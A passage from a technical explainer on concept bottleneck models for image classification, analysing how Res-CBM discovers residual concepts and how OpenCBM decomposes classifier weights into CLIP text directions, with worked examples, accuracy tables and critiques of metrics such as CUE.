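The order matters because training can change the unnamed vectors but not the word vectors. If training adjusted everything at once, an unnamed vector could learn what "red" already captures, and the weight of "red" would shrink. With two passes, the first uses "flower" and "red" to identify roses as well as those words allow, and the second uses the unnamed vectors to correct the remaining errors.

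The unnamed vectors may still carry more than missing concepts. The loss does not prevent one of them from pointing in nearly the same direction as a word in the bank. The penalty on A can also suppress information that a more complicated combination of the named concepts could supply, and the second pass can recover it. The accuracy gained from U is therefore an upper estimate of what new words would have to contribute.

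The product V·U serves the same purpose as R, the unrestricted layer of the PCBM-h, but it can use at most D directions. This limit restricts the CIFAR-100 model, which has 15 vectors for 100 classes, but not the CIFAR-10 model, which has ten vectors for ten classes. The product of a 10 × 10 matrix and a 10 × 1,024 matrix can equal any 10 × 1,024 matrix, so at this stage the CIFAR-10 model can represent the same corrections as a PCBM-h.

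An experiment with Label-free CBM is consistent with this count. Shang and colleagues added different numbers of unnamed vectors to that model on CIFAR-10, and accuracy rose with the number of vectors until it levelled off at about 15. Vectors beyond the tenth can make training easier but cannot add new linear corrections.

### The discovery loop

The second stage removes the unnamed vectors and builds named ones in their place. Each round has five steps:

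1. Create a new vector v, equal to the mean of the text vectors in the base bank plus random noise.
2. Delete one of the unnamed vectors from U, along with its class weights.
3. Give v a starting weight for every class, equal to the cosine similarity between v and CLIP's text vector for the class name.
4. Train in two passes as before. The first pass uses the named concepts and v, and adjusts v, its class weights and A. The second pass freezes all of these and adjusts the remaining unnamed vectors and their weights.
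5. Add v to the bank and begin the next round, until U is empty.

The first pass minimises

cross-entropy + 0.1 · (1 − s) + λ · (penalty on the weights)

where s is the mean cosine similarity between v and the M candidates closest to it, with M = 5. The first term favours a direction that helps to separate the classes. The second keeps that direction near words in the candidate bank.

Steps 1 and 3 start v in the region of the space that CLIP's text vectors occupy. Shang and colleagues use the mean of the base bank rather than the candidate bank because v might otherwise start too close to one candidate and immediately converge on it. The class names roughly indicate which classes v should favour until training finds better weights.

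This loop does not translate the unnamed vectors into words, although the method is usually described that way. The new vector starts from the mean of the base bank, not from the vector that step 2 deletes, and the loss that trains it contains only the named concepts and v. According to the published equations, the unnamed vectors therefore never influence the vectors that replace them. They show how much accuracy D extra directions could recover, and D sets the number of rounds, but each round starts a new search for a direction that reduces the errors of the named concepts. Liu, Zhang and Gu (2025), in *Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Models*, call the effectiveness of Res-CBM's residual structure "an open question".

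Res-CBM searches for concepts one at a time, so each new concept must be useful alongside the words already in the bank. Two concepts that help only in combination, as in the odd-or-even example of Yeh and colleagues, would be hard to find. Training still adjusts A in later rounds, so the weights of existing words can adapt to each addition.

### Why the loss uses five candidates

The simplest way to keep v near a word would be to reward its similarity to only the closest candidate (M = 1). But if the noise happens to place v closest to "plant", the loss draws it even closer to "plant", and "thorns" never has any effect. Shang and colleagues found that vectors trained this way tended to converge on one concept and stop changing, even when another word would have helped the classifier more.

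With M = 5, the loss might draw v towards "plant", "stem", "leaf", "branch" and "thorns", and the cross-entropy term can still partly determine v's direction among them. With a much larger M, the words are too varied to define a clear direction. Shang and colleagues report that vectors then oscillate between concepts, which lowers the final accuracy and the similarity to the closest word. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with ten vectors and settled on five candidates.

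The weight of 0.1 on the similarity term is also a compromise. When Shang and colleagues set it much lower, the discovered vectors had very little similarity to any candidate. When they set it much higher, v satisfied the similarity term but did not move towards concepts more useful for classification.

Because s is an average over five candidates, the similarity term of the loss can be lower at a point between the words than at any of the words themselves. Suppose that each pair of the five has a cosine similarity of 0.7. If v coincides with one of them, s is (1 + 4 × 0.7) / 5 = 0.76. If v points along the average of all five, its similarity to each is √0.76, so s is 0.87. Shang and colleagues expect the cross-entropy term to determine which of the five v converges to, but that term rewards only classification and does not specifically favour actual words.

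### The gap between a learned vector and its name

A discovered vector v thus has a closest word but is unlikely to match it exactly. The effect of this mismatch on the finished model depends on whether the model keeps v or replaces it with the word's text vector. Learning-to-search, the method of Yan and colleagues, replaces the vector and then refits the classifier. Res-CBM's equations add v itself to the bank, and Shang and colleagues describe no step that replaces it.

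If the model keeps v, part of each score comes from something that the name does not describe. Suppose v has length one and a cosine similarity of 0.8 to w, the text vector for "thorns". Then

v = 0.8·w + 0.6·n

where n is a vector of length one at right angles to w. The squared length of v divides into 0.64 along the word and 0.36 outside it, so 36% lies outside the name. In general, the share outside is 1 − cos². It is 19% at a similarity of 0.9 and 51% at 0.7.

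The concept score divides in the same way:

v·f = 0.8·(w·f) + 0.6·(n·f)

A photograph of a rose and one of a tulip might both score 0.20 for the word "thorns" in CLIP, so that score doesn't distinguish them. If n·f is 0.10 for the rose and 0 for the tulip, the learned vector gives the rose 0.22 and the tulip 0.16. The model displays this difference under the label "thorns", although none of it comes from the word. This is leakage, and the cross-entropy term encourages it, because n can take any direction at right angles to w, and training will favor one that separates the classes.

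The part of the vector outside the name makes up 36% of the squared length, but its share of the effect also depends on how much the images vary in each direction. If scores along w have a standard deviation of 0.02, scores along n have one of 0.04, and the two are uncorrelated, then n accounts for 69% of the variance in the learned score. CLIP's scores for a single word often vary little between images, so the part outside the name could easily account for most of the variance.

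One ablation gives more support than the equations do to the idea that the model replaces the learned vector v with the closest word. When the similarity term had a very low weight, accuracy fell, and Shang and colleagues compare the result to choosing concepts at random. If the model keeps v, a lower weight should leave training freer to find a direction that classifies well. A drop is easier to explain if the model uses the closest word, because that word may be a poor match for v. Difficulties in training could also explain the drop, so this is only a hint. Reporting accuracy both with the learned vectors and with the text vectors of their names would show how much of the gain remains after the replacement.

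*Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) objects more broadly that trainable concepts in a concept bank "lack semantic clarity". How strongly this objection applies to Res-CBM depends on how close its vectors are to their words, and on whether the classifier uses the vectors or the words.

### Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

The table compares Res-CBM with the earlier models, all using CLIP-RN50. For LaBo, it shows the largest bank that Shang and colleagues tested on each dataset.

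| Model | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | Concepts | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBM | 80.44 | 175 | 53.79 | 440 |
| PCBM-h | 87.57 | 175 and an unnamed layer | 66.83 | 440 and an unnamed layer |
| Label-free CBM | 86.77 | 143 | 67.45 | 892 |
| LaBo | 87.52 | 300 | 67.36 | 2,000 |
| Res-CBM | 88.03 | 237 + 10 | 67.91 | 372 + 15 |
| Linear probe | 88.58 | none | 69.95 | none |

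Res-CBM came within 0.6 points of the linear probe's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and within about two points on CIFAR-100. Its completeness is roughly 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 on CIFAR-100 by the formula from Yeh and colleagues. It was slightly more accurate than the PCBM-h on both datasets. Since the PCBM-h can represent any linear classifier of the image vectors, this difference must come from training.

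Res-CBM's lead over the other named models is small. On CIFAR-100 it was 0.5 points ahead of Label-free CBM, and Shang and colleagues report one figure per model, without the variation between runs. They also replaced LaBo's classifier with the one they used for the other models, to compare the concepts alone. In its original experiments with the same CLIP encoder, LaBo had reached 69.1% on CIFAR-100, more than Res-CBM. Res-CBM's clearer advantage is that it uses fewer concepts, 387 compared with 892 for Label-free CBM and 2,000 for LaBo.

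Several differences besides the 15 discovered concepts could explain part of the rise from the PCBM's 53.8% to Res-CBM's 67.9%. Res-CBM starts from a different concept bank. It also uses the cosine similarity between image and concept, where the PCBM uses a dot product that grows with the length of the image vector, and it rescales each concept's scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This rescaling alone can make a penalised classifier more accurate, because concepts whose raw scores vary little no longer need very large weights. The CIFAR comparison does not include the base bank's accuracy before discovery, so it cannot separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the discovered concepts.

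Shang and colleagues also trained Res-CBM on small samples, using a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14. On datasets of common objects, it was more accurate than the linear probe with one, two, four or eight labelled images per class. On fine-grained datasets, it led only with very few images, and the probe overtook it as the number grew, especially on flowers and birds. Named concepts are a useful constraint when examples are scarce, but with more data the probe can learn distinctions that the bank's concepts don't cover.

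### Before and after discovery

A second set of experiments isolates the discovery stage, using the birds and five subsets of LAD, an image dataset with labelled attributes. Shang and colleagues measured accuracy with the base bank alone, then again after adding 30 discovered concepts. For comparison, they trained an ordinary CBM on the attribute labels, which Res-CBM does not use. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

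| Dataset | Base bank alone | After discovery | CBM trained on attribute labels | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals (LAD-A) | 78.97 | 89.79 | 89.64 | 94.32 |
| Electronics (LAD-E) | 77.09 | 80.45 | 78.26 | 86.61 |
| Fruit (LAD-F) | 43.56 | 66.24 | 55.35 | 73.93 |
| Hairstyles (LAD-H) | 14.29 | 38.62 | 33.88 | 49.24 |
| Vehicles (LAD-V) | 75.48 | 83.01 | 79.07 | 86.71 |
| Birds (CUB) | 59.87 | 62.43 | 65.13 | 72.14 |

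Average accuracy rose from about 58% to 70%, three points above the CBM with labelled attributes. The largest gains were on hairstyles and fruit, where the base bank was weakest. On animals, fruit, hairstyles and vehicles, discovery closed two thirds to three quarters of the gap to the linear probe.

On the birds, Res-CBM closed only a fifth of the gap, reaching 62.4% against the supervised CBM's 65.1%. A PCBM that used only the names of the labelled attributes, with CLIP scores in place of the labels, reached 63.6%, slightly more than Res-CBM achieved with 30 discovered vectors. Shang and colleagues suggest that common concepts cannot capture the subtle differences between such classes, and that a specialised candidate bank would help. People describing everyday photographs rarely mention the plumage details that distinguish two sparrow species, so a list built from their descriptions will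 contain few of the words needed.

These figures are good evidence that the discovery stage adds useful information to the model, but weaker evidence that the names describe what the vectors learned. Adding 30 trainable vectors would probably raise accuracy whatever words were closest to them, and in this experiment Shang and colleagues don't compare them with 30 randomly chosen candidates or with the text vectors of the discovered words. Some of the gain could also come from the base concepts' weights, which continue to train during discovery. This probably matters less, because their learning rate is a tenth of the rate for the unnamed vectors' weights.

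### "Nectar" and "rough"

Shang and colleagues give two examples of discovered concepts, "nectar" and "rough". With the base bank, the model confused dragonflies with honeybees, and peaches with hawthorn fruit, because the images in each pair scored high on the same concepts. After discovery added the two new concepts, the model classified the example images correctly. The researchers explain that honeybees, unlike dragonflies, often gather nectar from flowers, and that hawthorn fruit has a rougher surface than a peach.

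A person can judge whether "rough" fits by looking at the fruit's surface, but nectar is usually too small or too deep inside a flower to see. A vector near "nectar" more likely responds to the flower, or to an insect sitting on one. If so, it would help with typical photographs of honeybees but could fail for a bee on a wall or a dragonfly on a flower. A user could foresee these failures from a name such as "insect on a flower", but a candidate bank of single words cannot supply one.

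Their supplementary material contains a similar case. The concepts "black" and "furry" are enough to separate a polar bear, a brown bear, a computer and an air conditioner. If a black television is added, it has the same values as the computer, so Shang and colleagues propose "Internet" as the missing concept. This distinguishes the two devices, but it is not a visible property. CLIP can still give it different scores for the two images, perhaps because captions associate the Internet with keyboards.

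Beyond these examples, the evaluation measures accuracy, similarity to the candidates and efficiency. It does not include human judgments of whether the discovered names describe the images that activate them.

### Concept Utilization Efficiency

To reward models that achieve high accuracy with few, simple words, Shang and colleagues introduced a measure called Concept Utilization Efficiency (CUE):

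CUE = 10,000 × accuracy / (N × L)

N is the number of concepts and L is the average number of letters in a concept. For Res-CBM on CIFAR-10, accuracy is 0.8803, N is 247 and L is 7:

CUE = 8,803 / (247 × 7) = 5.091

The measure counts letters because a count of concepts alone would favour compounds. "Green leaf" would count as one concept, while "green" and "leaf" would count as two, although the separate words can describe more classes. Shang and colleagues also observe that common words tend to be shorter, as "dog" is shorter than "canidae", and assume that CLIP works better with common words.

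On CIFAR-100, Res-CBM had a CUE of about 2.5, compared with 1.36 for the PCBM, 0.63 for Label-free CBM and 0.12 for LaBo with 2,000 concepts. The scores were much closer on CIFAR-10. The simplest PCBM scored 5.107, slightly higher than Res-CBM, although the PCBM's accuracy was almost eight points lower. Label-free CBM scored 5.057. When Shang and colleagues measured the length of names in words instead of letters, Res-CBM moved just ahead of the PCBM, at 3.507 against 3.482.

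The formula also rewards small banks too much. A CIFAR-10 model whose only concept is "red" could guess at random, reach 10% accuracy and score 10,000 × 0.1 / (1 × 3) = 333. CUE is therefore useful only for comparing models of similar accuracy. It also counts the letters in a concept's name without measuring how well the name describes the learned vector, so a poor seven-letter name scores the same as a good one.

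The measure is motivated by how few concepts a bank could need. In principle, log₂ n yes-or-no concepts are enough to distinguish n classes, which means seven for CIFAR-100. LaBo selects concepts separately for each class, so its bank grows in proportion to n. Shang and colleagues argue that a reasonable number lies between log₂ n and the number of entries in the image vector, since a bank as large as that upper limit need not lose any information. The lower limit assumes concepts that split the classes perfectly, which the words on the candidate list rarely do.

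### Limits and later work

Shang and colleagues name two limitations. Candidate banks are hard to build for fine-grained datasets, which the bird results confirm. Training also takes a long time because each discovered concept needs its own round, and the rounds must run one after another. The bird model needs 30. They suggest searching for several concepts in parallel. They also note that a single flat list does not capture how simple concepts combine into more complicated ones.

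Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, tested Res-CBM on a wider range of tasks, using ViT-L/14 on 11 datasets. Res-CBM averaged 83.4%, against 85.7% for LaBo and 87.4% for the linear probe. It was within half a point of the probe on CIFAR-10, but more than nine points behind on aircraft models (54.7% against 64.0%), more than seven on skin lesions and about five on birds. The important distinctions in these last three domains again need specialist vocabulary, though Res-CBM was a baseline in this paper, and a baseline's results also depend on how carefully other researchers configure it.

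The paper's own method, PCBM-ReD, averaged 87.0%. It first learns directions that can reconstruct CLIP's image vectors, and a multimodal language model names each direction from the images that activate it most. The method then selects names whose text vectors together reconstruct the image vectors well. Finally, it rewrites each image vector as a weighted sum of a few of these text vectors, discards the remainder and classifies the sum. Because the classifier receives only combinations of text vectors, it avoids the gap between a learned vector and its name that may affect Res-CBM. However, the weights serve as the concept scores, and they could still be a poor measure of whether a concept is present in the image.

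Liu and colleagues instead kept the learned vectors and removed the candidate bank. Their model, HybridCBM, combines concepts from GPT-3.5 with trainable vectors assigned to each class. After training, a small language model turns each vector into a phrase. They trained this language model on about 1.7 million concepts to reverse CLIP's text encoder, so it can produce phrases that aren't on a fixed list. HybridCBM reached 68.4% accuracy on CIFAR-100, half a percentage point above the published figure for Res-CBM.

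Liu and colleagues also found that accuracy depends little on whether a learned vector can be named. When they trained the vectors for classification alone, the vision-language model GPT-4o judged almost none of the phrases relevant to the images. They then added three constraints that kept the vectors specific to their classes, different from one another and distributed like the text vectors. The share of relevant phrases rose to 46.2%, close to the 48.5% for phrases selected from GPT-3.5's answers, while accuracy stayed at about 84.5%. Relevant names therefore require a constraint such as Res-CBM's similarity term, and high accuracy is not evidence that the constraint has worked.

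The same researchers varied the proportion of learned vectors in the bank. With five concepts per class, a bank of GPT-3.5's phrases averaged 83.2% over ten datasets, and a bank of only learned vectors averaged 86.8%, close to the linear probe's 87.1%. Trainable vectors can recover most of the missing accuracy by themselves, so it is important to know how much of Res-CBM's gain would remain if words replaced its vectors.

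For text classification, *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues, 2025) uses an unnamed residual only to decide when to stop adding concepts. A small language model labels the topics in each text, and the method groups these labels into candidate concepts. It ranks the candidates by their importance to an existing classifier and by how reliably that classifier's internal vectors reveal their presence. As it adds concepts, it trains two versions of the model, one with the residual, which is a connection to the classifier's vectors, and one without. When the two perform about equally well, it stops and removes the residual. The residual thus measures what is still missing, and the finished model contains only concepts that had names from the start.

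*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with a similar name to Res-CBM but a different goal, which is to make the residual respond when a user corrects a concept. The residual stays unnamed. The model treats the concepts and 20 residual variables as jointly Gaussian and learns how they vary together. If a user changes "red" from absent to present, the model updates each residual variable in proportion to its learned association with "red". In a PCBM-h, the unnamed layer's contribution would not change. Updating the residual makes corrections more effective, but the user still cannot tell what the residual variables represent.

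## OpenCBM: decomposing leftover classifier weights into concepts

Res-CBM has to train a new vector for every concept it adds. OpenCBM, which Tan and colleagues introduced the same year, looks for missing concepts without further training. It rebuilds a trained image classifier's weights from the text vectors of a user's concepts, then searches a list of phrases for those that best match the part of the weights that those concepts don't account for. These steps are all arithmetic on the weights, so a user can add, remove or replace concepts after training and see the effect immediately.

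### Training an image encoder to share CLIP's space

Tan and colleagues train their own image encoder because a frozen CLIP encoder may not separate similar classes well. However, CLIP's text vectors would mean nothing in the space of an ordinary network, so training has to keep the new encoder close to CLIP. For each class, they pass all N training images through CLIP's image encoder f and average the results. This gives one vector per class, the class prototype:

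P = (1/N) · Σ f(x)

They then train the new encoder g together with a linear classifier. For an image x whose class has prototype P, the loss is

β₁ · cross-entropy − β₂ · cos(g(x), P)

The first term rewards correct classification, and the second pulls the image's vector towards the prototype of its class. In the main experiment, β₁ is 1 and β₂ is 5. The encoder is a ResNet18, a small standard network pretrained on ImageNet, plus a linear layer that gives its output the same number of entries as CLIP's vectors.

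Tan and colleagues match images to prototypes rather than to their own CLIP vectors because CLIP places some images among those of another class, and the new encoder would copy these mistakes. On the birds, with both parts of the loss weighted equally, accuracy was 79.8% when matching image by image and 81.8% when matching to prototypes. Raising β₂ to 5 increased this to 83.3%.

The prototypes may also make the explanations less specific to each image. If the alignment were perfect, the vectors for all images of a class would point in the same direction, so the images would score alike on every concept. A rose photographed from above, with no thorns in view, would get the same relative score for "thorns" as one with a thorny stem. The alignment is only partial in practice, but training increases it. A concept score then partly reflects which class the encoder has recognised, which is a form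 of leakage.

### Rebuilding the class weights from words

As described earlier, a least-squares fit approximates each class's weight vector v by a weighted sum of the user's concept vectors t₁ to t_k, with coefficients α, and leaves a remainder R. Taking the dot product with an image's vector splits the class score in the same way:

v·g(x) = α₁(t₁·g(x)) + … + α_k(t_k·g(x)) + R·g(x)

The terms with coefficients form a CBM, since each multiplies a concept score by a class weight. The last term has no name and plays the same role as the unnamed layer of a PCBM-h. With this term, the model makes exactly the same predictions as the original classifier, even if the concepts are irrelevant. Without it, accuracy depends on how well the concepts cover what the classifier uses.

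Before CLIP, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) also wrote a classifier's weights as a sum of concept vectors and a remainder, in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*. They had to learn the vectors for their 660 concepts from images in which people had outlined each object or part, whereas OpenCBM can get a vector for any phrase from CLIP's text encoder. Their explanations show how much of the class score comes from the remainder. In one photograph that a network classified as a living room, "wall" contributed 24.8% of the score, "sofa" 9.3%, "table" 6.3% and the unnamed remainder 40.2%.

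### The search for missing concepts

To name the concepts missing from the user's list, Tan and colleagues compare R with a large list of candidate phrases in the following loop:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between R and the text vector of every candidate, and ignore the sign.
2. Choose the candidate t with the largest value.
3. Find the coefficient α that makes R − α·t as short as possible. If t has length one, this is the dot product R·t.
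4. Replace R with R − α·t, and move the candidate from the list to the set of missing concepts.
5. Repeat until the squared length of R falls below a threshold or the list is empty.

As a three-dimensional example, let R = (2, 1.5, 0.5), and let the candidates be "furry" = (1, 0, 0), "striped" = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "metallic" = (0, 0, 1).

| Round | R at the start | Similarity to "furry" | Similarity to "striped" | Similarity to "metallic" | Choice and coefficient |
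|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1.5, 0.5) | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.20 | "striped", 2.5 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0 | already chosen | 1 | "metallic", 0.5 |
| End | (0, 0, 0) | | | | |

Two words explain R completely. The loop never chooses "furry", although that word's initial similarity to R was 0.78, because "striped" already accounts for everything "furry" could have explained.

If "striped" is not on the list, the loop selects "furry" with a coefficient of 2 and then "metallic" with 0.5. This leaves (0, 1.5, 0) unnamed, with a squared length of 2.25, about 35% of the original R's 6.5. The user now sees "furry" as the most important missing concept, and only the unnamed 35% indicates that a better word may be missing from the list.

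### Matching pursuit without refitting

The loop is a version of matching pursuit, a standard signal-processing algorithm for approximating a vector with a few entries from a long list. *Greed is Good* (Tropp, 2004) describes two forms. Ordinary matching pursuit keeps every entry available, so it can choose the same one again and correct its coefficient, and the remainder shrinks to zero if the list spans the space. Orthogonal matching pursuit refits the coefficients of all the chosen entries after each round. OpenCBM's loop differs from both because it deletes each chosen candidate and leaves its coefficient fixed.

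If a user notices the unnamed 35% in the example and adds "striped" to the list, the loop continues from (0, 1.5, 0), chooses "striped" with a coefficient of 0.9 and stops at (−0.72, 0.96, 0), with 22% of the original squared length still unnamed. It cannot go back and reduce the coefficient of "furry". A joint refit would set "furry" to 0, "striped" to 2.5 and "metallic" to 0.5, leaving nothing unnamed. OpenCBM's least-squares step can do this if the user runs it again on the original and discovered concepts together, but only after the search has chosen the names.

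Zhou and colleagues had used a more careful search. They refitted all the coefficients for each candidate, then added the one that left the smallest remainder. This takes more computation, but it measures how much each candidate adds to the words already chosen.

### What a negative coefficient means

Because the loop ignores the sign of the similarity, it can choose a concept that points away from R and give it a negative coefficient. A high score for that concept then lowers the class score. This is often sensible. In the flower example at the start, the class "tulip" had a weight of −2 for "thorns" because thorns are evidence against a tulip.

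Some negative coefficients only correct for overlap between words. If the search starts from R = (0, 1.5, 0) with "furry" and "striped" as candidates, it chooses "striped" with a coefficient of 0.9 and then "furry" with −0.72. But R is at right angles to "furry", so it contains no evidence for or against fur. The negative coefficient cancels the component along "furry" that "striped" added, and a user would be wrong to read it as evidence against fur.

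A negative coefficient does not stand for the opposite concept either, so subtracting "day" is not the same as adding "night". Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, compared CLIP's text vectors for 71 pairs of antonyms. The cosine similarity within pairs averaged 0.72, whereas vectors pointing in opposite directions would have a similarity of −1. Adding "not" to a word changed its vector even less, with an average similarity of 0.87 to the original.

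Much of this similarity comes from a part that all text vectors share. When Bhalla and colleagues subtracted the average text vector, the similarity of antonyms fell to 0.14. This implies that even two unrelated words have a similarity of roughly 0.67 before the subtraction.

The shared part can distort OpenCBM's search, and the published steps don't correct for it. The initial fit removes most of the shared part from R, because the user's concepts contain it too. If the loop then subtracts a word with a coefficient of 1, it subtracts the shared part as well, and the dot product of every other word with R falls by about 0.67. A word unrelated to the class now has a strongly negative dot product, so the loop may choose it next. Refitting all the coefficients after each round would prevent this.

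Zhou and colleagues allow only positive coefficients because people find negated concepts harder to understand, and Bhalla and colleagues do the same. This restriction makes it harder to name the evidence against a class in a classifier's weights. If thorns count against "tulip", for example, that evidence would have to stay in the unnamed remainder, or appear under a positive name such as "smooth stem" if the list contains one.

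### Accuracy on the birds

OpenCBM reached 83.3% accuracy on the bird dataset, compared with 74.3% for Label-free CBM, 75.5% for a linear probe on CLIP-RN50, and 79.9% for an ordinary ResNet18 with the same extra layer. The 83.3% is the accuracy of the complete classifier, including the unnamed term R·g(x). The 3.4-point gain over the ordinary ResNet18 shows that CLIP's prototypes helped to train the encoder, but, as with a PCBM-h, it is not evidence about the concepts.

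To test the named part alone, Tan and colleagues rebuilt the weights from random samples of LaBo's concept list for the birds. The approximate counts in the table are based on the full list of 10,000 concepts. The reconstruction error is the squared length of R, summed over all classes.

| Share of LaBo's list | Concepts (approx.) | Reconstruction error | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 287.7 | 44.1 |
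| 6% | 600 | 232.7 | 61.1 |
| 8% | 800 | 138.1 | 64.0 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 68.1 | 80.3 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 32.4 | 82.9 |

With 20% of the list, the named concepts alone come within half a percentage point of the complete classifier's accuracy. Tan and colleagues conclude that LaBo's list is highly redundant. Another possible explanation is that CLIP-RN50's vectors have 1,024 entries, so a bank of about 1,000 concepts can rebuild almost any weights, whatever its phrases mean. Accuracy reaches 80% at about that size. Repeating the test with nonsense phrases, as Yan and colleagues did for their method, would show how much of the 82.9% accuracy depends on what LaBo's concepts mean.

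The results for 500 and 600 concepts are more informative, because so few vectors cannot rebuild arbitrary weights. In these results, accuracy with the named concepts is 22 to 39 points lower than the complete classifier's, and a search for missing concepts would have to close that gap.

Tan and colleagues compared a bank containing LaBo's first three concepts for each species with one containing the first five. Accuracy on the yellow-breasted chat, a North American songbird, rose from 50% to 94.4% with the larger bank. In the photograph they analyse, the highest-scoring concept, "yellow-breasted chat has a yellow body with black streaks", contains the bird's name. The highest-scoring new concept is "closely related to the yellow-rumped warbler". Neither phrase helps a user much in understanding what the classifier detects in the image, since the first names the answer and the second describes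 ancestry.

### What the search found

To test the search itself, Tan and colleagues started with Label-free CBM's concepts for the birds and searched two lists for missing ones. They used LaBo's list and a list of 2,000 concepts that they generated by asking a language model for the ten most important features of each species. For the yellow-breasted chat, the first few names found included "tree" from LaBo's list and "melodious song" from the generated list.

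Tan and colleagues suggest that the search turns to more varied concepts when the vectors for visual features are not accurate enough, and that such results could inspire experts to discover new knowledge. If most photographs of chats show them among branches, "tree" might reveal that the classifier relies on the background. OpenCBM can test this because it can subtract the direction of any phrase from the weights of every class. If removing "tree" made the model misclassify many chats, that would be some evidence for the name.

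"Melodious song" cannot describe anything in a photograph. Like the "loud, rasping voice" in Label-free CBM's list, the phrase may have a text vector close to some visual feature of songbirds. It may also be a side effect of the search, which can pick up unrelated words after the first round. Its coefficient would help distinguish these explanations, since a negative one would mean the phrase counts against the bird.

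Tan and colleagues give no quantitative score for the discovered names. They do not measure how much accuracy the names restore or ask people whether the names fit the images. The discovery test therefore shows that the search returns readable phrases, but not that these phrases are what the original bank lacked.

A separate experiment gives some evidence that text directions have meaning in OpenCBM's space. Tan and colleagues removed the direction of each species' name from the classifier, one at a time. On average over three trained models, 173.6 of the 200 species became harder to recognise when their own name was removed. Removing the names should have less effect if the encoder had lost its connection to CLIP's text vectors. Removing unrelated phrases as well would show how much of the effect is specific to the right name. Even a strong result would validate only species names, which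 are closely tied to the prototypes, and not words for parts or colours.

### Different words for the same weights

Even a perfect reconstruction does not identify the missing concepts. Add a fourth candidate, "spotted" = (0, 1, 0), to the worked example. Now R can be written in at least two ways:

R = 2.5 · striped + 0.5 · metallic

R = 2 · furry + 1.5 · spotted + 0.5 · metallic

Any blend of the two also works, such as 1.25 of "striped", 1 of "furry", 0.75 of "spotted" and 0.5 of "metallic". All of these give the same class score for every image, so test data can't show which is right. The choice still matters if a user edits the model, because deleting "spotted" has no effect on the first version but changes many predictions in the second.

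Tropp notes that every vector has infinitely many representations when the list contains more entries than it needs to span the space. A common remedy is to prefer the representation with the fewest words. He proves that this shortest representation is unique, and that orthogonal matching pursuit finds it, if the number of words m satisfies

m < ½ · (1/μ + 1)

where μ is the largest similarity, ignoring sign, between any two entries on the list. For a five-word answer, μ must be below 0.11. The average similarity of 0.72 between antonyms already puts the limit at 1.2, so with CLIP's text vectors the guarantee covers only single words. The search may still find the shortest answer in practice, but the theorem gives no assurance that it will.

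The class weights are not unique either. A classifier trained with cross-entropy predicts probabilities that depend only on the differences between class scores. Adding the same vector u to the weights of every class shifts all the scores for an image by u·g(x), so it changes no prediction. But it does change R, and therefore the names that the search returns. Subtracting the average weight vector from every class before the search would remove this ambiguity.

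Tan and colleagues respond to the large number of possible combinations by arguing that interpretable machine learning aims to find one understandable model among many equally accurate ones. This is a good argument for choosing a model to use, but it is weaker when the aim is to learn what an existing classifier relies on, because several understandable answers may fit equally well and suggest different things about it.

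Another approach gives each word its own value without fitting the words together. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) labels each of a set of learned directions with its closest word, then takes the dot product of each direction with a classifier's weights. In the example, this would give 2 for "furry", 2.5 for "striped" and 0.5 for "metallic". These values do not depend on the order of a search or on the other words in the list, but they include the overlap between "furry" and "striped" twice, so they cannot show whether "furry" adds anything beyond "striped".

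### Long remainders that hardly matter

The search tries to make R shorter, although, as noted earlier, length is a poor guide to importance. The effect on predictions depends on how much R·g(x) varies between images. If S is the covariance matrix of the image vectors, the variance of this term is

variance of R·g(x) = Rᵀ S R

In the worked example, suppose images vary independently along the three axes, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 1. The variance of R·g(x) is then 0.04 + 0.0225 + 0.25 = 0.3125. The third axis, which "metallic" describes, accounts for 80% of this variance but only 4% of R's squared length. The loop still chooses "striped" first. If "striped" is not on the list, 35% of R's squared length stays unnamed, but that part accounts for only 7% of the variance.

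The bird results show a similar mismatch. Going from 500 to 600 concepts reduced the reconstruction error by 19% and raised accuracy by 17 points, while going from 600 to 800 reduced the error by 41% but raised accuracy by only 3 points. The random choice of concepts may explain part of this unevenness, but an error measured on the weights cannot show which concepts separate species that the model confuses.

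OpenCBM's search needs no images, which makes it fast and convenient, but it therefore cannot distinguish a direction that separates many images from one along which they hardly differ. A search could instead choose the candidate whose scores on real images best predict R·g(x), which would require images but no labels. A more direct approach is to examine the bottleneck's mistakes. *AnyBottle* (2026) compares a bottleneck with a more accurate classifier trained on the same image vectors, and considers only concepts that are relevant where the two disagree. In each round, it adds the concept that best explains the bottleneck's current failures.

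### The same algebra applied to CLIP's image vectors

Other researchers have used similar decompositions to describe what CLIP represents, without any particular classification task. SpLiCE, the method of Bhalla and colleagues, decomposes the vector of a single image instead of a classifier's weights. Its vocabulary consists of 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases that are common in the captions of CLIP's training images. For an image vector z and a matrix C of text vectors, it finds weights w ≥ 0 that minimise

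‖C·w − z‖² + 2λ · Σ w

The second term keeps most of the weights at zero, so a typical image gets 5 to 20 words. Before fitting the weights, SpLiCE subtracts the average image vector from z and the average text vector from each word, because CLIP's image and text vectors otherwise lie in separate regions. It also solves for all the weights together, so an early choice of word cannot distort later ones.

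The results are further evidence that distance is a poor measure of meaning. SpLiCE often reconstructed image vectors about as closely from random vectors as from words, but the reconstructions from words were much better for classification. Bhalla and colleagues think this is because CLIP's vectors contain a lot of information unrelated to an image's content. If the same is true of classifier weights, a long remainder in OpenCBM doesn't necessarily mean that an important concept is missing.

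A SpLiCE description is also easier to check, because anyone can look at the image. When Bhalla and colleagues averaged the descriptions of ImageNet's monarch butterflies, "lilac flowers" was prominent, and nearly half of the validation images of monarchs showed purple flowers. But SpLiCE describes what is in the images, so it doesn't show whether a classifier uses the flowers to recognise monarchs.

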